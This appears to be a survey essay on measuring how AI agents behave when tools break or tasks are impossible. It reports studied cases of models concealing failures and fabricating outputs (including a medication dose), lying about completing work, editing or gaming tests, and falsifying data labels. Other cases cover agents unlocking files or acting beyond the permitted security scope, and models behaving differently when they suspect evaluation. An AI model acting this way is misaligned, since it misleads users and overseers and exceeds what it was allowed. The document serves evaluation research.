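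Changing what an agent can do may help more than changing its instructions, but it carries risks. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change file permissions, one model, DeepSeek-V4, went from 9.7% to 81.9% correct on the locked files. Unlocking the files was a good repair in the experiment because the lock was a fault. In an office, somebody may have locked a file for a reason, and an agent that unlocks it to finish its task causes a new problem.

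Tool design also affects how agents respond to faults. In He and colleagues' flight experiment, the interface cued the agents to look up the reservation again. Removing the cue reduced the number of runs in which they did so from 61 to 18 out of 115, and increased the number in which they relied on the false report from 76 to all 115.

Tool designers could also prevent some silent faults from reaching the agent. In Kaynar and colleagues' payload experiment, agents fabricated less than half as often when the tool reported that data was unavailable as when it returned only part of the data. A tool that reads sales records could count the rows it should return and report an error if any are missing. Including the expected count in the result would be a weaker safeguard, since the agent would have to compare the numbers itself. The agents in the airline test failed to notice even that a return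 flight left before the outbound one.

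## Impossible tasks, missing inputs and abstention in AI models

If a user asks a model to read a value off a chart but forgets to attach it, the model should report that the chart is missing, because trying again won't help and no other source has the image. A model should also report the problem if a question has no answer, or if the tests for a programming task contradict its written specification. In all three cases the request itself is defective, whereas an agent with a broken tool can often finish the job another way.

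Impossible tasks simplify scoring. No run can end in a correct answer, so each ends in either a fabrication or an honest failure, and the honest-failure share is the share of runs in which the model reports that it can't do the task. But the tester has to be sure that the task is impossible and decide which responses count as reporting this.

### Missing images and broken tools

OpenAI publishes a system card, a document on safety testing, with each major model. The December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), describes three kinds of induced fault:

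- Missing image: the testers removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and checked whether the model tried to answer anyway.
- Broken tool: the model had to answer questions that required web browsing, but every call to the browsing tool returned an error.
- Impossible coding task: the model had to complete programming work that the testers had designed to be impossible.

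The card also estimates how often the models deceived users in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The table shows the rates for the "Thinking" versions of two models.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |
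| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding task | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Ordinary ChatGPT conversations | 7.7% | 1.6% |

GPT-5.2 looks much more honest than its predecessor in ordinary conversations, but much less honest when an image is missing. Both results can be right because the rate of dishonesty in ordinary conversations depends on how often each problem comes up as well as how the model responds to it, and most users who ask about an image remember to attach it.

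OpenAI attributed part of the increase to prompts with strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer". A model that obeys this instruction cannot report that the image is missing. But strict requirements can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose from 34.1% to 54% with lenient ones. Whether the requirements were strict or lenient made almost no difference to GPT-5.1's rate.

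The coding result is harder to interpret because the 25.6% may include some runs that many users would not call deceptive. In some tasks, the request didn't match the code the model had been given, and GPT-5.2 tended to write the entire missing codebase from scratch. OpenAI did not intend this but considers it arguably benign, because the model was making a good-faith attempt and not falsely claiming success.

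### How OpenAI's tests changed

For OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), testers took conversations representative of recent ChatGPT use, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and automatically labeled any deceptive behavior. They used this test mainly to catch large regressions before release. They did not deliberately remove images or break tools, so such faults appeared only as often as they occurred in the sampled conversations.

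OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses a similar method. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 on some categories of deception and worse on others. It seemed to fabricate facts more often, but OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal details from conversations caused false positives. These results measure something different from the missing-image figures, so they can't be used to extend those figures beyond GPT-5.2.

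OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also reports tests with induced faults. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra did. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. On slightly updated versions of the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were nearly eight times (coding) and nearly 16 times (search) those of GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model than Astra.

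Ratios like these show an improvement but not how much of the problem remains. A tenfold reduction could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, does give rates of 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2% for Astra on a related test of misleading claims about what the model can do.

Outperforming GPT-5.6 may not mean much on some measures, because OpenAI had found that it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks. However, the rates of deception in ordinary use should be lower than in the September tests, which left out the standard instructions OpenAI gives its models to discourage deception and used coding tasks chosen because they were likely to provoke it.

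### Agents that conceal failure

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks in which something essential was broken or missing. They cite Arlat and colleagues' work on fault injection as inspiration. In some tasks the agent had to answer a question from a file, and in others it had to download a document and usually do something with it.

They compare what the agent tells the user with what actually happened. Let g be the user's goal, R the agent's final report, and τ the full record of its actions. The function Φ is 1 if the task looks successful and 0 if it looks like a failure. The agent has concealed a failure if:

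Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Under this definition, a report is dishonest if it implies success when the record shows failure, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. An agent can still make things up as long as it tells the user, for example by noting that a made-up file's contents are synthetic.

The table shows how often four of the models concealed a failure. In the third row, concealment means using the wrong file without telling the user.

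| Situation | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool is broken | 27.5% | 62.5% | 70% | 97.5% |
| File lacks the necessary information | 67.5% | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| File is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | 40% | 42.5% | 65% | 62.5% |
| Agent has no download tool | 55% | 72.5% | 47.5% | 92.5% |
| File to download does not exist | 42.5% | 0% | 60% | 62.5% |

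In one run, the agent searched for the dose of a blood thinner, logged "Dose found: None", and then gave the user a specific dose. When asked to download a file that didn't exist, most of the models sometimes wrote a fake one, saved it under the requested name and passed it off as the real document. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus did this in 70% of those tasks.

The agent couldn't download anything in either set of download tasks, and the sets differed only in whether the file existed online. Puzzlingly, GPT-5 concealed the failure in 72.5% of tasks in one set and in none in the other. Guo and colleagues think OpenAI's training against deception probably explains why GPT-5 did well on download tasks, but that doesn't explain the 72.5%. GPT-5 also judged every model, including itself.

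The wording of the request made a large difference. The researchers reran some of the tasks with three models that had concealed failures especially often:

| Change to the request | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No required answer format | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
| No second task after the download | 90% → 70% | 90% → 76.3% | 62.5% → 60% |
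| Explicit instruction not to guess and to report problems | 63.8% → 25% | 83.3% → 50% | 77.5% → 30% |

The explicit instruction worked much better here than a similar one did in Kaynar and colleagues' experiments with partial data. One likely reason is that most of these faults, unlike missing rows, were obvious to the agent.

The format result matches what OpenAI found with missing images. Developers often require a fixed format because other software has to read the answer, so removing this requirement may not be practical. They could instead add a permitted value that means "no answer" and test whether the model uses it.

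### Tests that contradict the specification

The studies above need a judge, usually another AI model, to decide whether a response was honest. ImpossibleBench, which Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2025, largely avoids that need. According to Guo and colleagues, it changes existing coding tasks so that the written specification and the unit tests directly conflict.

For example, the specification might require a list in ascending order while a test checks for descending order. Any program that passes the test must then violate the specification. A model that passes might have reversed the order, edited the test, or written code that detects the test's input and returns the expected output. The tester can count passes automatically without working out which of these happened.

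When a test contradicts the specification, a pass is strong evidence that the model violated the specification but weaker evidence that it was dishonest. The model might have noticed the conflict, chosen to follow the test, and told the user. A failure is also ambiguous, because the model may have followed the specification, tried to cheat without success, or written bad code. The tester still has to read the model's final message to find out whether it reported the conflict.

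### Abstention as a safe response

When a model declines to answer because it can't do so reliably, researchers call this abstention. It is the closest thing a question-answering model has to a safe state, since the user knows to look elsewhere. But people will stop using a model that abstains from questions it could have answered, just as they would stop using a valve that keeps closing for no reason. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of only impossible tasks, so testers need to mix in similar tasks that the model can do.

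*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers reasons to abstain other than missing images. Its 20 datasets include questions that have no known answer, leave out necessary details, rest on a false premise, have no single objective answer, or depend on outdated information. The paper tested 20 models and found that using a larger one helped little.

They also found that additional training in reasoning, which improves performance on hard problems, reduced abstention by an average of 24%, even in mathematics and science, which such training usually focuses on. One plausible explanation is that the training rewards correct final answers and uses only problems that have them, so the model gets little practice in recognizing unanswerable problems. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention, but the researchers did not think it fixed the models' underlying difficulty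 in reasoning about uncertainty.

A more recent result shows that an average score can hide this weakness. In OpenAI's tests on HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations, GPT-5.4 scored 62.6%, close to GPT-5.2's 63.3%. But OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 asked for much less context, which made its answers more precise when the user had supplied enough information and worse when something might be missing. Asking for the missing detail is often better than abstaining, because the user may be able to supply it.

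### How the definition changes the score

The result of an impossible task can depend heavily on what the tester counts as deception. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025. On an impossible coding task, GPT-5 initially had a deception rate of 57%. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the rate fell to 2.1% when the only change was a stricter definition of deception.

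Apollo reported an average rate of 2.46% for GPT-5 across 24 environments. Without that one change in definition, the average would have been about 4.75%, almost twice as high, assuming each environment had equal weight and nothing else changed.

The change also weakened a separate conclusion. Apollo Research had originally found that GPT-5 was less likely to deceive when it recognized a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The coding task contributed to this pattern because GPT-5 often appeared to deceive there but showed little sign of recognizing a test. After revising its analysis, Apollo found no consistent relationship between recognizing a test and deceiving within individual environments, and no longer considered the pattern clear evidence that GPT-5 was adjusting its behavior.

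According to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, Apollo reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. These three rates are more useful to compare with each other than with GPT-5's 57% or 2.1%, unless Apollo confirms that the task and definition stayed the same. A laboratory could make comparisons with earlier results possible by keeping old transcripts and rescoring them whenever it changes the definition.

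### Whether the model recognizes a staged fault

Unlike a valve, a language model can sometimes distinguish a test from an emergency. If it infers that testers probably made a task impossible on purpose, its response may not show what it would do when a task is impossible by accident.

This is the main objection to a prominent result for GPT-6 Astra. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test around very difficult or impossible security exercises to check whether a model that couldn't succeed legitimately would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. In its launch post, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The system card gives 55.4% for Sol, and a later run of a slightly updated test gives 59.6%, with Astra still at zero. Astra also solved 1.3% of the exercises legitimately. None of these runs used OpenAI's production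 safeguards.

Critics argue that the setup was easy to recognize as a test, and OpenAI's own findings lend this some support. OpenAI used another model to search Astra's written reasoning for thoughts about how it would be graded or monitored, and found significantly more of them in this test than in ordinary coding work. Most were about whether the task was intentionally impossible. OpenAI suggests treating evaluations with this kind of reasoning much like ones a model has already seen in training.

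That doesn't prove that Astra behaved well because it suspected a test. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target this evaluation. It did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, though, and Astra may have applied what it learned there. Reading a model's reasoning can't show which explanation is right. Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, so a transcript that doesn't mention testing is weak evidence that the model didn't suspect a test.

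Recognizing a test can make behavior worse as well as better. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated environment, and the model often considered that the environment might not be real. It went outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. These figures overstate the danger if Astra went out of scope only when it correctly believed that nobody could be harmed. But the institute notes that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope.

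In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Because of this awareness and a testing period of only three days, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

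One way to reduce the problem is to use real tasks instead of invented ones. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' work, reconstructed the situation in each, and had both models continue from the same point. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior, meaning actions that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's. That is a 53% reduction, far short of the fall to zero in the security exercises.

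Astra's reasoning still showed awareness that it might be under evaluation in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so openly expressed suspicion doesn't explain the improvement. The simulation was also fairly convincing. An AI judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

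Replaying real work, like waiting for a well-built valve to fail, produces few failures to study. More than 54,000 tasks produced only about a hundred examples of serious misbehavior from the two models combined, and few of those tasks may have been impossible. A tester could remove a file or disable a tool in some of the reconstructed tasks, then check whether the models became more suspicious than in the untouched ones.

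## Whether failure behaviour can be scored apart from capability

A model may do well on a failure test simply because it is good at most things. If so, the test adds little to an ordinary benchmark, and a developer who trains a bigger model can present the better score as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked how far this problem affects common safety benchmarks.

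They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of those tests on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between capability and each safety benchmark. This correlation compares two rankings, and is 100% if both put the models in the same order and about zero if the orders are unrelated.

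MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two common benchmarks for alignment with human preferences, had correlations with capability of 78.7% and 62.1%. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench behaved much like another ability test. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low and recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability. But a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, as they point out, since a test that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation near zero.

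A tester can try to keep capability from affecting a failure score by comparing each system under faults with its own fault-free run, or by looking only at the failures and asking what kind they are.

### Comparing a system with its own fault-free run

If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks normally and 60 when its tools fail, it keeps 60/80 = 75% of its performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio, capped at 100%, as one of 12 reliability measures. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Most models scored close to the maximum under injected faults, so the measure hardly distinguished them.

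The result depends on how harsh the faults are. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 20%. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, a single permanent fault could disable every tool, and the agents kept only 40% of their average score.

The ratio also does not completely remove the effect of capability, because a more capable agent may attempt longer sequences of tool calls and so run into more faults. If each call has a 20% chance of failing, an agent that makes three calls has about a 51% chance of encountering no faults, while one that makes ten has about an 11% chance.

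An erratic agent can also look robust. When Kraishan repeated fault-free runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 ended in the same state 84.4% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 41.7%. In the fault-injected trials Kraishan used to compare model versions, the figures were 68.3% and 42.1%. By this measure, Claude lost about a fifth of its performance and DeepSeek-V3 lost nothing, though the samples are small and don't match exactly. A likely reason is that DeepSeek-V3's results already varied so much that one more disturbance had no visible effect.

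### What the honest-failure share adds

The honest-failure share is an example of the second approach because it divides honest failures by all failures. Kaynar and colleagues published the first three columns of this table for runs with a fault, and the other two are calculated from these by division.

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Honest-failure share | Wrong answers among answers given |
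|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 83% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 49% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 72% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 68% | 58% |

Claude Haiku ranks second on correct answers but last on the honest-failure share, so the share contains information that the success rate does not. The other three models rank in the same order on both measures, so the difference between the rankings comes entirely from Haiku. The Spearman correlation between the two measures is 40%, right at Ren and colleagues' cutoff, but four models are far too few to make that figure reliable.

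A confused agent can also score well on the share. Kaynar and colleagues count a run as an honest failure if the agent produces no answer, so an agent that wanders until it reaches its 20-step limit gets the same credit as one that explains what went wrong. Some of Llama-3.1-8B's honest failures may be of this kind.

A more basic flaw is that an agent can raise its share by giving up more often. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks:

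| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Honest-failure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| Gives up on 20 tasks it could solve | 40 | 10 | 50 | 83% |
| Solves 20 tasks on which it used to fail honestly | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The number of fabrications is the same in all three rows, but the least useful agent has the best share and the most useful has the worst. The safe failure fraction has the same defect, so a cheap power supply that kept shutting the heater down could improve a sensor's rating.

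This partly explains why Claude Haiku came last. It fabricated about as often as Llama-3.1-70B (19.0% versus 18.7%) but gave nearly twice as many correct answers. Most users would have good reason to prefer it, even though its share is 23 points lower.

Multiplying by the failure rate removes the distortion:

fabrication rate = failure rate × (1 − honest-failure share)

The fabrication rate is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 for the original agent and 0.60 × 0.167 = 0.10 for the one that gives up too easily. But this rate has the opposite weakness, because it tends to fall as ability rises and failures of any kind become rarer. Kaynar and colleagues' four models rank in almost exactly the same order by fabrication rate as by success rate. A tester therefore needs to report the share of failures that are fabrications alongside the rates of correct answers, fabrications and honest failures.

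Kaynar and colleagues tried remedies including an instruction to be honest and a supervising monitor. Each of these raised the share from 68% to about 75%, but only the monitor also raised the rate of correct answers.

Rabanser and colleagues deal with the same flaw in their measure of harm. They score severity only on tasks where the agent broke a rule, for example by refunding the wrong amount. A violation counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 depending on how serious it is, and the severity score is one minus the average. An agent with ten of the most serious violations in 100 tasks scores zero. If it also commits ten minor ones, its score rises to 0.375, although it has done more harm.

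Their combined safety score therefore uses the violation rate multiplied by the average severity. In this example, that product rises from 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 to 0.20 × 0.625 = 0.125, so the extra violations count against the agent. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

### Knowing when not to answer

AA-Omniscience applies the same idea to factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The models have no tools, and their instructions are to answer only if confident. An AI grader marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is:

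incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Of the questions the model did not get right, this measures the proportion it answered wrongly. Apart from the partially correct answers, it is one minus the honest-failure share.

The benchmark also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models they tested.

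The table combines their results with later ones. The last column is calculated from the published scores, as are Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate and Gemini 4 Carbon's percentage of correct answers.

| Model and date of result | Correct | Hallucination rate | Incorrect, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, November 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
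| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, October 2026 | 68% | about 69% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |

The GPT-5.5 figures come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more*. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at the time, but when it didn't get a question right, it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The last two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. That version dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

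In the new version, Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, compared with 46 for Fable. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. None of the three most accurate entries is among the three with the lowest hallucination rates.

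This is good evidence that a model's factual knowledge can vary separately from its tendency to admit ignorance. Jackson and colleagues also found that a model's general intelligence score did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate. Grok 4.20 later set a record for not hallucinating although it was well behind the leading models on general ability, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*.

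Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-Omniscience as a component of its current Intelligence Index. That comparison is now harder to repeat with the same index, because any correlation between the two would come partly from AA-Omniscience being counted in both.

The hallucination rate can also make a model that rarely answers look better than it is. In September 2026, before the new version, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Its net score was not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than 44% of the questions correctly. It probably refused most of them.

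The HalluHard benchmark, which tests models in three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, seems to contradict these results. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that larger models hallucinated less within each family. The average hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5, and from 79.5% for Claude Haiku to 60% for Claude Opus.

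Part of the explanation may be that the two tests' rates use different denominators. HalluHard's rate covers everything the model was asked, so a model that knows more has fewer opportunities to make things up. AA-Omniscience's rate leaves out the questions the model answered correctly.

A model's failure behaviour can vary widely with the situation. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lower hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience but the lowest honest-failure share in Kaynar and colleagues' main experiment, which used broken tools. Models are explicitly told to abstain when unsure on AA-Omniscience, but they were not in that experiment. Developers can't use a test of factual questions to predict how an agent will behave when a tool breaks.

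### Changing the model's size or reasoning

Changing one thing in the same model is more informative than comparing two models, because two models differ in many ways besides ability and the comparison can't show which difference matters. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, the rate of correct answers barely changed, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, increasing for every model and every type of fault. The honest-failure share fell from 68% to 53%.

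This is the strongest evidence that failure behavior can change while success stays the same. A tester who recorded only whether the agents finished their tasks would have concluded that written reasoning made no difference. But the comparison covers only runs with a fault, so it doesn't show whether the change affected ordinary performance.

More reasoning is not always safer, though. Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which deliberate at length before they act, with ordinary versions from the same families. Across 450 matched pairs of trials, the reasoning versions:

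- treated the faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often
- changed their next action 10.4 points more often
- recovered about as often, with a difference of 2.4 points that could easily be chance.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Kaynar and colleagues compared some written reasoning with none, whereas Kraishan's ordinary models already had an instruction to work step by step. The reasoning models may also have noticed some problems without mentioning them, which Kraishan's grader would have missed. Kraishan's result depends heavily on one model family, Qwen, where the gap in noticing problems was 16.6 points, and three pairs of models are too few to support a general claim about reasoning.

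Iannillo and colleagues' "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance" offers weaker evidence about model size than its title suggests. It compared two versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, one with 20 billion parameters and one with 120 billion. Under faults, the two kept nearly the same share of their fault-free scores, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 39 percentage points worse to 37 points better for the larger model, which leaves room for a large effect in either direction.

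The two models were also about equally good at the tasks. On completed runs without faults, the larger one scored 8.37 out of 10 and the smaller one 8.13. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a more capable model tolerates faults better.

With faults injected, the larger model finished 91.1% of its runs and the smaller one 95.6%. About half of that gap was already there without faults. The larger model received more faults per run, 4.6 compared with 3.9. This may have contributed to the gap, though the experiment can't establish that.

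The software around the model may matter more. In the same experiment, agents built with the LangChain framework lost about 4.3 points out of 10 under faults, and those built with the other two frameworks lost 0.8 to 0.9 points more. Iannillo and colleagues call this difference suggestive, since chance could explain it and one of the frameworks exposed its agents to several times as many faults. If the difference is real, a failure score for a model alone will poorly predict how the model behaves inside a particular product.

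### Reliability over two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues grouped their measures into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and they describe all four as independent of raw ability. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools' data, and asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Reasoning models were generally more reliable, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

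Robustness, safety and calibration generally improved with model size, but discrimination did not noticeably improve on GAIA, and some of the newest models did worse. Calibration measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate, while discrimination measures whether its confidence distinguishes the tasks it got right from those it got wrong. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no clue as to which tasks it got wrong.

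Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task and so vary more from run to run. Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of:

(2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of repeated runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

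This formula can separate consistency from ability only while ability is moderate. An agent that succeeds in half of all runs can score anything from 0 to 1, but one that succeeds in 95% of runs scores at least 0.81, however its failures are distributed. As models approach perfect scores on a benchmark, their consistency on it has to rise too.

Mistakes in the answer key also distort results more as models improve. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. If the key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident. If 3 tasks in 100 have a wrong key, they account for about 3% of the recorded failures of an agent that really fails half the tasks, but about half the recorded failures of an agent that really fails only three. Most of a very good agent's recorded failures may therefore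 come from errors in the test.

### Noticing a fault takes ability

The best argument against scoring failure behaviour apart from capability is that an agent can't report a fault it hasn't noticed, and noticing often takes knowledge. In one of Kraishan's examples, the clue to a corrupted value was a fuel level higher than the tank could hold. To catch the error, an agent has to remember the size of the tank and compare the two numbers, which is the kind of reasoning ordinary benchmarks measure.

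Recovery depends on ability even more directly. When Kaynar and colleagues allowed agents to unlock files, DeepSeek-V4 solved most of the tasks, but Llama-3.1-8B's solve rate rose only from 0% to 4.2%. DeepSeek-V4 was also the most accurate of their four agents and fabricated the least.

Still, ability doesn't fully explain how often models fabricate. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost as many tasks correctly as DeepSeek-V4, yet fabricated more than three times as often. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of runs with partial data.

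Failure behaviour should be easiest to score apart from capability when a fault produces a clear error message. Reading "permission denied" takes little skill, and Kraishan's agents rarely missed an explicit error. If an agent reads such a message and then makes up a figure, lack of ability is a poor explanation. When a value is silently corrupted, the same wrong answer could come from an agent that would have reported the problem if it had been able to detect it. Testers should report scores for the two kinds of fault separately, because averaging them mixes honesty with skill.
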